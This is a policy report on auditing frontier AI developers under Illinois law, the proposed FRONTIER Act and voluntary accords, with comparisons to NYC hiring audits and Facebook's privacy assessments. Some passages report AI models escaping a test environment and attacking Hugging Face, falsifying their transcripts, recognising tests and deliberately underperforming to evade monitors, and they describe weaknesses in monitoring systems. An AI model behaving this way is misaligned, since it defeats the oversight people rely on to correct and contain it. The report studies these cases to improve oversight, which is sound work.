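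Read literally, the clause on IVOs lets companies set security conditions only to protect business secrets, so a company might have no clear right to stop an IVO from copying dangerous biological information that has no commercial value. The Illinois wording handles that case better, but it doesn't require a company's conditions to be reasonable.

### A claim the auditor cannot confirm

Suppose Developer A reports that its new model answered 110 of the 200 questions correctly, or 55 percent. A's framework requires it to withhold any model that scores above 60 percent, meaning at least 121 correct answers. If the graders marked 11 correct answers as wrong, A should not have released the model.

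An auditor could check the grading cheaply by having a biologist regrade 30 of the 90 answers marked wrong, chosen at random. If 11 of the 90 grades were mistaken, the sample would include at least one mistake more than 99 percent of the time.

But the answers might help someone make a weapon, so A requires the auditors to read them in a room at its office, without taking notes or copying anything. The auditors also may not discuss the answers with anyone outside the audit firm. The firm's biologist is an independent contractor, so they can't discuss the answers with her.

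The lead auditor, an accountant, sees 200 answers and 110 ticks. He can't tell whether an answer marked wrong really is wrong, and he can't take it to someone who can. Without notes, he also can't compare the test's dates and settings with A's computer records to confirm that A reported every run.

The Illinois act expressly allows each type of condition that A set. A court might hold that security conditions cannot override the right to necessary materials, but the act doesn't specify which takes priority, and the audit would probably be over before a court ruled. The auditor can truthfully report that A ran its test and recorded 55 percent, and many readers would take this as confirmation of the score. He could add that nobody had checked the grading, but the act doesn't clearly require him to, and he may be reluctant because A will choose next year's auditor.

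A could have protected the same information and still allowed the check by vetting the biologist, having her sign a confidentiality agreement, and keeping her notes in a safe at the office. Charnock and colleagues note that reviewers in US patent cases read an opponent's source code on a secured computer, with every inspection logged and no copies leaving the room. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO could argue that excluding a vetted expert is not "narrowly tailored," but a compliance auditor could not.

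### Assessors inside the company

On-site review does not have to weaken an audit. In September 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed "embedded assessments," in which outside assessors work at a developer's offices with about the same access as its own risk assessors. That access would cover the company's running systems as well as its documents, staff and models. The proposal focuses on risks from the AI agents that companies use internally to write code, run experiments and train other models.

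The paper describes two trials. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the system that monitors its internal agents. The tests found previously unknown weaknesses. One was a flaw in how the system labeled agents' activity, which could leave some of that activity unmonitored. METR called it "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An auditor who read only the monitoring policy would almost certainly have missed it.

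In July and August, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research investigated an incident in which OpenAI's internal models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their visit was planned for two days but lasted six. They worked through about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries, partly with AI tools that were often unreliable and cost about $400,000 to run.

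The investigators could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They estimated that about 10 percent of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. In about 7 percent of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had used techniques that made the record differ from what they had done. An auditor with access to "all materials" would have received the same incomplete and partly false record.

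The trials show that outsiders can find serious problems this way, but both were small. One tested part of one system and the other investigated a single incident, so neither resembled a yearly audit of a whole company. Charnock and colleagues want continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. They also want developers to give a specific reason whenever they refuse a request for information.

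Two companies had already promised something similar when the paper appeared. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting an outside team and giving it "ongoing access," desks and company laptops. He said the team could publish its findings, subject to some redactions. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators employee-like access.

Critics worry that assessors who share an office with a company's staff will adopt the staff's views. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the arrangement is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Charnock and coauthors suggest that colleagues outside the company periodically review the embedded team's findings. This should help, although those reviewers would learn about the company largely from the team. Working on site also doesn't ensure that assessors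 are competent, as the American meat inspectors showed.

### Secure access from outside

Giving assessors access to models' internals over the internet would keep them at a distance from the company's staff, but the company would have to rely on the assessors' own security. A thief with an assessor's login might be able to steal the weights or remove safety controls. On-site assessors can use company machines in a locked room. European Central Bank inspectors already work this way, with secured offices and read-only access to a bank's systems.

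As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest having an AI system analyze or summarize information that is too sensitive to share. That could work for a narrow question, such as how many training tasks mention biology. But if the company chooses and runs the AI system, the auditor is again relying on the company. The OpenAI investigation also showed how unreliable such tools can be.

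Assessors could also write tests for the company to run on versions of the model saved during training. Or the company could let assessors send prompts to those versions through the same kind of connection that customers use. Testing saved versions is cheap and doesn't delay a release. It works better for evaluating the model than the systems around it, because a copy of a company's monitoring system may not match the real one and soon goes out of date.

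### What tests of behavior cannot verify

Some safety claims would be hard to confirm even if a company let auditors question its models without limit. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that laws and guidelines increasingly call for evidence that something is absent, such as a hidden objective or a tendency to escape control. A behavioral test records only what a model does during the test, so it cannot distinguish a model that conceals a hidden objective while being tested from a model that has no such objective.

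The strength of a clean result as evidence depends on how often the test would expose a model that has the problem. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden objective. If the test would expose such a model 90 percent of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1 percent. If the test would expose it only 5 percent of the time, because the model usually recognizes the test and behaves well, a clean result lowers the chance to about 9.5 percent. The assessor also has no good way to find out which of these detection rates is closer to the truth.

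Models sometimes recognize that they are being tested. Charnock and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o3 in which signs of this in the model's written reasoning rose from 2 percent to over 20 percent during one stage of training. In August 2026, the nonprofit lab Transluce reported that leading models behave differently depending on who they think is asking. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to answer employees of AI labs more cautiously. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognized the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the reasoning of newer models no longer shows this.

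A model can also hide its abilities. OpenAI found that its Astra model, when prompted to do so, could deliberately underperform in ways that escaped monitors built to detect this. The finding shows that the model can underperform, not that it tends to, but it affects how to interpret Developer A's result. A score of 80 percent would prove that the model can answer the questions, but a score of 55 percent shows that it can't do better only if it wasn't deliberately underperforming.

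Seth and Sankarapu limit their argument to severe risks and accept that tests of behavior are often adequate for narrower claims. Such tests can show that a model has a capability, or measure its bias or reliability under specified conditions. Their argument also has little effect on compliance audits, since auditors there check whether the company ran the tests it promised.

Their account overstates what the Illinois act requires. The act requires a company to describe how it manages the risk that a model will circumvent oversight, not to prove that the model never would. A company can meet that duty with containment and monitoring designed to work even if the model has a hidden objective, and auditors can test those safeguards directly. Seth and Sankarapu reply that such controls only compensate for a tendency that remains in the model. That is true, but the controls are still useful when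 nobody knows the model's objectives. Their account fits the FRONTIER Act better, because that act requires an IVO to judge whether safeguards are "adequate to ensure" an acceptable result.

Better tests of behavior may also solve part of the problem. Anthropic's automated alignment tests missed severe misalignment in a model called "Hacker-Opus," but a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack showed that the model had a strong tendency to take part. Chiodo wants auditors to sample what models do when they don't detect that they're being observed, but Steinhardt doubts that sampling ordinary use will reveal new problems before they cause harm.

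Looking inside a model could help when its behavior is ambiguous. One study that Seth and Sankarapu cite used linear probes, simple statistical tools that read a model's internal activity. The probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest ones. In a separate blind exercise, teams that had both the data and tools for studying a model's internals were much better at finding its hidden objective than a team without the data. Access to the data may explain the difference as well as the tools do.

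These methods are not ready to certify a model. If one response in 10,000 were deceptive, then in a million responses the probes would catch 95 to 99 of the 100 deceptions and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Seth and Sankarapu themselves consider the science too immature to close the gap alone. They recommend that laws limit how much weight behavioral tests can carry, and that companies try out tests of a model's internals under their existing voluntary agreements with evaluators.

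Training records offer more modest evidence. A bad tendency can appear partway through training and then stop being visible in the finished model, so auditors may find it by examining earlier versions. They can also sample the tasks a model trained on and check whether any rewarded cheating. Companies guard these tasks closely, but a small sample would probably be of little use to a competitor.

### Access terms that a law needs to fix

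A law should specify the access and rights an auditor needs to reach a conclusion. It should explicitly grant access to staff and running systems as well as materials, since companies and auditors will otherwise argue about what "materials" means. It should let the auditor choose which records to sample, bring in vetted experts, and keep working notes, if necessary in a safe on the company's premises. Without these rights, Developer A could make the check on its grading ineffective without hiding any documents.

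The law also needs a deadline for granting access and someone other than the company to decide disputes about what is "reasonably necessary." A regulator could settle a dispute within days, while a lawsuit could outlast the audit. Security conditions should be no stricter than their purpose requires, and that purpose should include protecting public safety as well as business secrets.

Access to internals and training records should depend on the conclusion the auditor has to reach. An auditor checking whether A ran its 200 questions doesn't need the model's weights. An IVO asked to rule out a hidden objective should be able to get them, and if it can't, it should state that it could not rule one out.

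The parties can negotiate most of the remaining terms, such as whether auditors work on-site or remotely, whose computers they use, how the company vets them, and when interviews take place. Companies know their own security best, and these choices usually make little difference to what an auditor can conclude.

Illinois could make the most useful change at almost no cost by requiring auditors to report any access they requested but did not get, and any claim they could not confirm as a result. A company that imposes very strict security conditions could then no longer receive a report that looks as thorough as its competitors'. The requirement would not force any company to reveal a secret.

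## What follows from an audit report

Suppose an Illinois auditor gets all the access it needs and finds that Developer A released its most capable model of 2028 without first running its test of 200 questions about biological weapons. The auditor reports that Developer A has not substantially complied with the act. Developer A must publish that conclusion, but the act doesn't require it to withdraw the model, run the test or answer the auditor.

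### An unfavorable report in Illinois

The act makes A hire an auditor every year but sets no date by which the auditor must finish. The deadlines start when A receives the report. If the report arrives on March 1, 2029, A has until March 31 to put a "high-level summary" of the findings and a redacted copy of the report on its website. A must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the act.

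A will presumably write the summary, since the act doesn't assign that task to the auditor. A could begin with the eleven models it tested and mention the twelfth only in the last line. But it could not legally claim full compliance, because a materially misleading statement about compliance with its framework is a separate violation.

A may redact the report on the same grounds as its framework, such as trade secrets and public safety. It could redact the wording of the 200 questions, but not the fact that it skipped them. It might also be able to redact a sentence explaining that engineers were still changing a safety filter on release day.

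Nobody has the job of checking these redactions. The Illinois act entitles the attorney general, on request, only to a version "with redactions." California's vetoed SB 1047 would have given the attorney general access to the full report. If the Illinois attorney general suspected A of hiding too much, the office could sue over a noncompliant document and seek the original during the lawsuit, but it would have to start the case without knowing what A had removed. The act exempts full reports from public-records requests, so its drafters evidently expected the state to obtain some.

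An unfavorable audit finding is not itself a violation, though the conduct behind it may be. The penalty clause covers false statements and failures to publish a required document, hire an auditor, report an incident or follow the framework.

| What the auditor reports | Has the company violated the act? |
|---|---|
| It skipped a test that its framework promised | Yes, by failing to comply with its framework |
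| The executive in charge of safety cannot stop a release | Only if the framework promised that power |
| It ignored last year's recommendations | No |
| Its test is too weak to detect a dangerous model | No |

The auditor's opinion would not bind a court. The attorney general would have to prove that A skipped the test, and A could argue that the auditor had misread the framework. Only the attorney general could seek the penalty. Someone injured by A's model could still sue under ordinary negligence law, and would probably try to use the published report as evidence.

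The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one. The act doesn't set out how to count violations. If A had skipped the test for three models, a court might find one violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million, or three, with a maximum total of $7 million. California's law has no higher maximum for repeat violations, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

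These sums are small compared with the value of an early release. If the test takes three days and the model earns $10 million a day, skipping it brings in $30 million sooner. The penalty clause provides only for money, not for an order to stop. Large developers need a current disclosure statement on file to operate a frontier model in Illinois, but a bad audit doesn't affect the filing. A could keep selling the untested model while the lawsuit ran.

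### Daily penalties and a right of reply in the FRONTIER Act

The compliance audit in the federal bill has the same 30-day deadline for publication, but a company that breaks its framework could pay far more. The bill sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, and each day a violation continues counts as a new one. If A ran the missing test 40 days after the release, the maximum could reach $40 million. A would argue that it broke its framework only on release day and owed at most $1 million.

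The US attorney general could sue for the penalty and ask a court to order compliance. A state attorney general who had opted in to receive reports under the bill could do the same, but a federal lawsuit over the same violation would pause the state's.

Federal officials would also see more than Illinois officials. One clause would give the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security only a redacted audit report, but another would require a developer that redacts any publication under the same section to send the Under Secretary the original. For adequacy assessments, the independent verification organization (IVO) would send its report directly to the Under Secretary. If an official thinks too much has been redacted from the public version, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review the redactions.

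The largest developers would have to reply to their assessors. Suppose an IVO reports on June 1 that Developer B's safeguards are inadequate. B has until June 15 to tell the IVO what it has done or intends to do. The IVO then has seven days to give its opinion on whether that is enough. By July 1, B must publish the redacted assessment and send the Under Secretary a response that includes the IVO's opinion.

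B could apparently reply that it intends to do nothing. The bill penalizes a developer that blocks access, misses these deadlines or misrepresents the facts to the Under Secretary, but it doesn't list inadequate safeguards, or a refusal to improve them, as a violation. B might still face a penalty if its framework fell below the federal minimum requirements. The Under Secretary must also write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action," and those rules could make some recommendations binding. Without them, a company could fail its adequacy assessment every six months without breaking the law.

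### Emergency orders

Under the bill, an IVO that concludes that a model's inadequate safeguards pose an "imminent catastrophic risk" must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary may suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, with or without a referral.

The Secretary can begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary finds that the danger is too urgent to wait. The table shows one possible case in which the Secretary acts without notice.

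| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The IVO concludes that the risk is imminent |
| 3 | Last day for the IVO to refer the matter |
| 4 | The Secretary serves a provisional order |
| 14 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 44 | Last day for a decision, if the request came on day 14 |
| 49 | The provisional order lapses, 45 days after service |

To keep the model suspended, the Secretary must issue a final order, with a written finding and the facts behind it, before the provisional one lapses. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but only with a new finding based on current facts. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

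A developer could not contest a provisional order in court until a final order had replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. If the Secretary issued the final order on day 45, the developer would already have lost 41 days. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse instead, the developer might never get a ruling on whether it was lawful. Only the federal district court in Washington, D.C., could review a final order, and it could overturn one that was arbitrary or unlawful. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court decided otherwise.

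Speed is a good reason to let an official act before a judge does, but the bill gives that official a vague standard. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk." Read literally, this definition covers any model that carries a catastrophic risk today, even if any disaster is likely to be years away, because only the risk has to be present, not the harm. A Secretary could use that reading to stop a model with little justification, and a cautious IVO could refer every doubtful case. Congress could avoid both problems by requiring that the harm itself be likely to occur soon.

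Neither compliance auditors nor auditors in Illinois would have a duty to make such referrals. The Illinois act also gives no official the power to suspend a model because of an auditor's findings.

### Federal displacement and Illinois's alternative

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would displace state requirements on transparency, audits and incident reporting, but only those that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. The bill doesn't define "new," so Illinois could argue that duties it enacted before the federal law are not new. The sponsors clearly intend to displace the Illinois act, since their summary names it as a target, but a court would give more weight to the text.

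If the sponsors' reading prevailed, state duties could end before federal ones began. If the bill became law on January 1, 2027, developers would have until January 1, 2028, to publish federal frameworks, but section 9 has no delayed start. California could lose the power to enforce its existing framework requirement a year before the federal deadline.

Some companies would also avoid audits. A developer with $600 million in revenue last year and $800 million in AI spending over three years would need an audit in Illinois but would fall below the federal spending threshold. States could still apply laws that don't target AI developers, such as negligence law. The Illinois attorney general could opt in to enforce the federal duties, with much larger penalties than those under state law.

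To avoid duplicate rules, Illinois lets the state agency designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as equivalent. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rules instead. If it breaks them, it also violates the Illinois act, so the state attorney general can still sue.

To qualify, the federal rules must require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to Illinois's. The voluntary federal review of new models that President Trump established by executive order in June 2026 would therefore not qualify. The FRONTIER Act's compliance audit might not either, because the Illinois audit covers incident reporting and the federal one checks only whether a company followed its framework. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that California and New York have no such condition on federal audits.

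### Hiring software in New York City

New York City has an AI audit law, but enforcement has been weak. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission a yearly bias audit. The auditor compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and races. The employer must post a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

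About five months after the law took effect, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024). They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13.

The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, an employer that gives a software score a weight of 40 percent, and interviews and experience 30 percent each, needs an audit. Another employer with the same software doesn't need one if it gives the score 30 percent and the other two factors 35 percent each.

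Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers it, and the law offers no formal way to challenge that decision. An employer that posts no audit results may not use the kind of tool the law regulates, may have decided that the law doesn't cover it, or may be hiding a bad result. The study calls this "null compliance" because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't.

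The same freedom makes the published results hard to interpret. Auditors report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool advances 50 percent of men and 38 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.76. A common rule of thumb treats anything below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, and nearly all the posted audits reported ratios above that. The tools may be fair, but employers with worse results may also have chosen not to post their audits.

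Local Law 144 sets no passing score, so a low ratio doesn't violate it. Publishing a low ratio could still help someone sue under discrimination law. The penalty for not posting an audit is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but a discrimination case can cost much more.

The city has relied on complaints to find violations, although applicants often can't know how much weight an employer gave to a tool. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the first two years of enforcement and called the enforcement "ineffective," according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75 percent of the calls never reached the responsible department. That department had reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's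 staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set.

The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post audits, according to the comptroller's newsletter, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. The city agreed to most of the recommendations, such as training staff and asking some employers to demonstrate their tools. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since become more aggressive in general and has a new commissioner, more money and more staff. Tougher enforcement may expose more defective audits, but employers can still decide that the law doesn't cover them.

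Illinois will have less trouble with companies that post no audit, because its thresholds for computing power and revenue leave less room for judgment and the state will publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements. If a company on the list has posted no audit by the end of 2029, anyone can ask why. The comptroller's other finding applies more directly to Illinois. A published report is of little use unless a competent official reads it, and the act requires state officials to review companies' incident reports but not their audit reports.

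### Facebook's privacy assessments

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had a stronger position with Facebook, because it had ordered the checks and could demand the results. In 2012 it settled charges that Facebook had shared information that users believed was private. The FTC's order required Facebook to hire an independent assessor to examine its privacy program every two years for 20 years. Facebook had to send the FTC the first report, but later ones only on request.

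The accounting firm PwC carried out the early assessments. One covered the two years to February 2017 and found that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. During that period, in December 2015, Facebook learned from press reports that the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on its users through a personality quiz. Facebook later estimated that the data covered up to 87 million people, most of them friends of those who took the quiz.

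PwC had assessed Facebook mainly against controls Facebook had designed. Such controls can work as intended and still allow an outside app to collect too much data, just as Developer B can follow its framework and still release a dangerous model. The FTC opened its investigation after news coverage in March 2018, not because of anything reported in an assessment.

In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the 2012 order. Weak assessments did not prevent a severe penalty once the FTC had other evidence. The payment was 5,000 times the maximum Illinois penalty for a first violation. A new order let the FTC approve and remove the assessor, and barred the assessor from relying primarily on what management said, but the Illinois act contains neither rule.

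### Protection from lawsuits for audited companies

An honest audit can create evidence against the company that pays for it. *Null Compliance* suggests that this risk gave New York employers a reason not to look for bias, or not to publish what they found. No federal agency had offered a safe harbor, a promise not to hold companies liable for what a required audit revealed.

Some reformers want to protect companies from lawsuits if they pass an outside check. California's Senate Bill 813, introduced in 2025, originally proposed giving AI developers a defense against claims for injury and property damage if a licensed private body had certified their model. Supporters hoped this protection would persuade companies to accept demanding standards.

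The danger is that an easy audit would protect a developer as much as a demanding one. Suppose a developer has a 2 percent chance each year of causing a $4 billion accident and would have to pay for all of it. Its expected cost is $80 million a year. A safeguard that costs $30 million a year would halve the chance.

| Rule | Yearly cost without the safeguard | Yearly cost with the safeguard | What the company does |
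|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | $80 million | $70 million | Buys it |
| Full protection after a $1 million audit that ignores the safeguard | $1 million | $31 million | Drops it |
| Full protection after a $5 million audit that insists on the safeguard | $85 million, because it pays for the audit and fails it | $35 million | Buys it |

In this example, a shallow audit with legal protection would be worse than no audit, because it would double the risk and leave victims without compensation. A demanding audit would strengthen the case for the safeguard, raising the company's saving from $10 million to $50 million. Victims would still bear the cost of accidents that the safeguard failed to prevent.

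Past experience suggests that shallow audits are a serious possibility. Under Gujarat's old system, auditors missed most plants that exceeded the limit for airborne particles. If a clean report had protected a plant from lawsuits, about half of all plants would have been protected while exceeding the limit.

Brundage and colleagues favor "targeted safe harbors" for good-faith auditing and safety research, but only for auditors who follow established best practices. They also warn against creating a "liability gap," in which nobody is responsible for harm. Protecting auditors is a more modest step than protecting developers. The FRONTIER Act protects IVOs unless their willful misconduct causes death or serious injury, but it leaves the developer's liability in place.

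A legislature could also protect developers more narrowly, by limiting the protection to risks that the auditor examined in depth and withdrawing it if the company misled the auditor. Or it could bar plaintiffs from using the audit report as evidence but let them prove their case in other ways. This last option would make companies less afraid of candid audits without reducing what they owe for accidents, though some victims would lose their best evidence.

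The argument for any such protection is weaker where the law requires an audit, because a company can't choose to skip the audit. Illinois's act offers developers no protection and states that it does not limit existing rights or remedies. Developers there will still have a reason to tell their auditors as little as they can, but legal protection would remove it only if it applied after bad reports as well as good ones.

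## Requiring audits or leaving them voluntary

In December 2026, six AI companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. No law required them to, and Illinois's first mandatory audits are still a year away. If companies will accept audits without a law, supporters of a mandate have to show what a law would add.

### What a mandate adds to a promise

A legal mandate for audits covers companies that would not volunteer for them, as well as companies that would volunteer at first but later stop. It also lets the state penalize companies that do not comply.

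Suppose audits are voluntary, and Developer A promises one every year while Developer B promises none. A is audited in the first year but cancels the second audit to free its engineers, because a rival is about to release a better model. The two companies have had one audit between them in two years, and neither has broken the law. Under the Illinois act, both would have to hire an auditor every year, which would mean four audits over the same period, and the attorney general could seek up to $1 million from either company for a first failure.

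A mandate still covers only companies above its thresholds, and it lasts only until a legislature changes it. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, which would override for three years any state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. If the draft became law on July 1, 2027, Illinois might be unable to require audits until mid-2030, two and a half years after they were due to begin.

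The penalty is limited too. A company that skipped its first audit might save about as much on the auditor's fee as it paid in fines, though later violations carry a higher maximum fine.

### The White House accord

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg came up with the idea and circulated the draft, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

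The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarizes:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that stop them from breaking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
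- an independent external auditor or evaluator that also assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The third layer is a review of internal controls. It is not an adequacy assessment, and it doesn't clearly include checking whether the company followed its published framework. Developer B could pass with well-run controls that enforce a very weak rule.

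| | White House accord | Illinois act |
|---|---|---|
| Who agreed or has to have an audit? | Six signatories | Every large frontier developer |
| What does the auditor check? | Whether internal controls work | Compliance with the act's main duties, and internal controls |
| Who receives the findings? | A committee of the company's board | The company, then the state and the public, with redactions |
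| What if a company hires nobody? | No penalty | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
| When does it start? | Auditor hired by December 31, 2026 | Yearly audits from January 1, 2028 |

Microsoft's and Amazon's leaders attended the lunch where the executives agreed to the accord, but neither company signed it. Cohere and G42, which have published safety frameworks, haven't signed it either. A company that hasn't signed may still support oversight. Newsweek reports that in December Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, called industry standards a good first step but not enough, and wanted governments to set limits in law in 2027.

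Trump called the accord "morally binding." Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it and describes the accord as a stopgap while Congress is deadlocked. A signatory that openly abandoned the accord would face only criticism, though one that falsely claimed to have had an audit might violate a state ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

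The accord may also change less than its four layers suggest. According to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies were already taking some of these steps in some form or had promised to. The accord's text does allow for later laws that would make the steps compulsory.

### The December deadlines

The accord had no dates at first. Trump then created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) and met the six companies on December 3.

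At that meeting the companies agreed that by December 31 they would form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timeline for their technical controls. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. They will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance, in the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

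These steps come in an awkward order. An auditor hired on December 31 could start work a month before the company has standards for the controls the auditor is supposed to check. The board committee could then meet before the auditor has found anything, since even a limited audit takes weeks to a few months. The first board review will probably rest mostly on reports from the company's own staff.

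Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, noted on December 6 that the pledges were still voluntary and that there was no set date for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet the deadline by signing a contract for a very narrow audit. The accord also allows an "auditor or evaluator," so one company could hire an accounting firm to examine its procedures and another could hire a testing group to examine one model. The four layers and the December dates don't specify what the auditor may see, whether the public will learn the result, or whether the audit will be repeated the next year.

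The accord's main advantage is speed. It set the deadline for hiring auditors about three months after the signing, while Illinois left almost 18 months between the governor's signature and the first audit duty. If all six companies go through with serious audits, their auditors will gain a year of practice before the Illinois requirement begins. If some don't, legislators will have evidence that companies may not keep voluntary promises.

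### Whether enough auditors exist

Opponents of an immediate mandate argue that few people have the skills that audits need, and that a law would force companies to buy poor audits before more people can learn those skills. Trump made a simple version of the point about skills when he told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models.

There is a shortage of AI auditors. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025), a British study of whether to professionalize AI assurance, calls the field fragmented and its efforts "largely ad hoc." The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* from DSIT, the UK's technology department, identifies quality, skills and access to information as problems in the market. Both documents are about checks on AI in general, though, and frontier audits would need far fewer people than a market that also covers hiring software.

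Suppose twelve developers each need a team of eight auditors for six months. That is 48 person-years of work, or about 50 full-time auditors. Permanent teams of the same size would take 96 people. Large accounting firms could easily supply the staff who check records and approvals. The biologists and security researchers would be harder to find, because the developers want to hire them too.

Some organizations can already do parts of the work. METR and Redwood Research have investigated AI companies from the inside, and the big accounting firms have experience with compliance reviews. Pairing the two kinds of organization, as Homewood and colleagues suggest, would probably be enough for a compliance audit of Developer A's test records, but it might not be enough to judge whether A's safeguards could prevent a catastrophe.

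The six signatories agreed on December 3 to find auditors within 28 days, which also weakens the argument that there are too few qualified auditors for a mandate. Either there are enough for six large companies, or the companies expect to buy less demanding audits than critics of a mandate have in mind.

Supporters of a mandate reply that a legal deadline would lead firms to train the missing auditors. Suppose a firm spends $3 million to train a team and earns a profit of $300,000 on each yearly audit. It needs ten audits to recover the money, which takes two and a half years with four clients that must buy an audit every year. If the clients can cancel at any time, the firm may never recover the money and has good reason not to train the team.

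This argument is right about the number of auditors but not necessarily about their quality. The EU's large platforms all found auditors, though most of these auditors avoided hard judgments about systemic risk, and Gujarat's mandate created a market for very cheap reports. A deadline guarantees demand for any audit that meets the legal requirements. If a cheap audit meets them, a firm that trained an expensive team will lose clients to one that didn't.

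Public money could help improve the quality of audits. The European think tank interface wants the EU and its member states to support a market for outside assessment through competitions and grants, and to consider expanding their own capacity to test models. Government testers would also be useful if private auditors turned out to be too few or too lenient.

### Standards, cost and secrets

Critics also object that there is no agreed way to audit a frontier developer. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, supports part of this objection in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). It points out that tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know remain very hard to build, and that people disagree about which risks matter most.

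These are serious problems for an adequacy assessment but matter much less for a compliance audit.

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, supports outside assessment "in appropriate contexts" and wants evaluation methods and best practices to develop alongside longer-term standards. This is a reasonable research plan, but requiring that work to be finished before a law passes would give the companies too much control, because they write many of the standards. The accord's signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. If a mandate had to wait for them to finish, they could delay it by working slowly.

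Governor Newsom signed California bills on independent audits in September 2026, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). His office describes the new laws as the first US standards for independent audits and assessments of AI, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

The cost objection is weak for the largest companies, because a $1 million audit is a small expense for any company the Illinois duty covers. The FRONTIER Act would cover companies with much less revenue, but only those that spend heavily on AI, so the same audit would add at most about 0.3 percent to their AI spending.

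The Illinois act doesn't require companies to delay a release until the audit is done. Such a delay could cost more than the auditor's fee, but that objection applies mainly to laws that would require approval before release.

Leaks are a better reason for caution. An auditor who knows about unpatched security flaws is a target for thieves, and one who works for several developers could carry secrets between them. If each of twelve developers admitted five auditors, sixty more people would know some of the industry's most sensitive information. But voluntary audits create the same risk. The Illinois act also lets a company choose its auditor and impose security conditions, so a company would have to admit someone it distrusts only if it distrusted every qualified auditor. The objection would be stronger if the state chose the auditor.

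### False reassurance

A weak audit, such as PwC's assessment of Facebook's privacy controls, can be worse than none if people who see a clean report stop looking for problems.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) names eight conditions that outside assessment has to meet to be effective. It warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important ways that AI causes harm, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. It gives the example of New York City's law on hiring software, which seems to have been too narrow to change much of what employers do.

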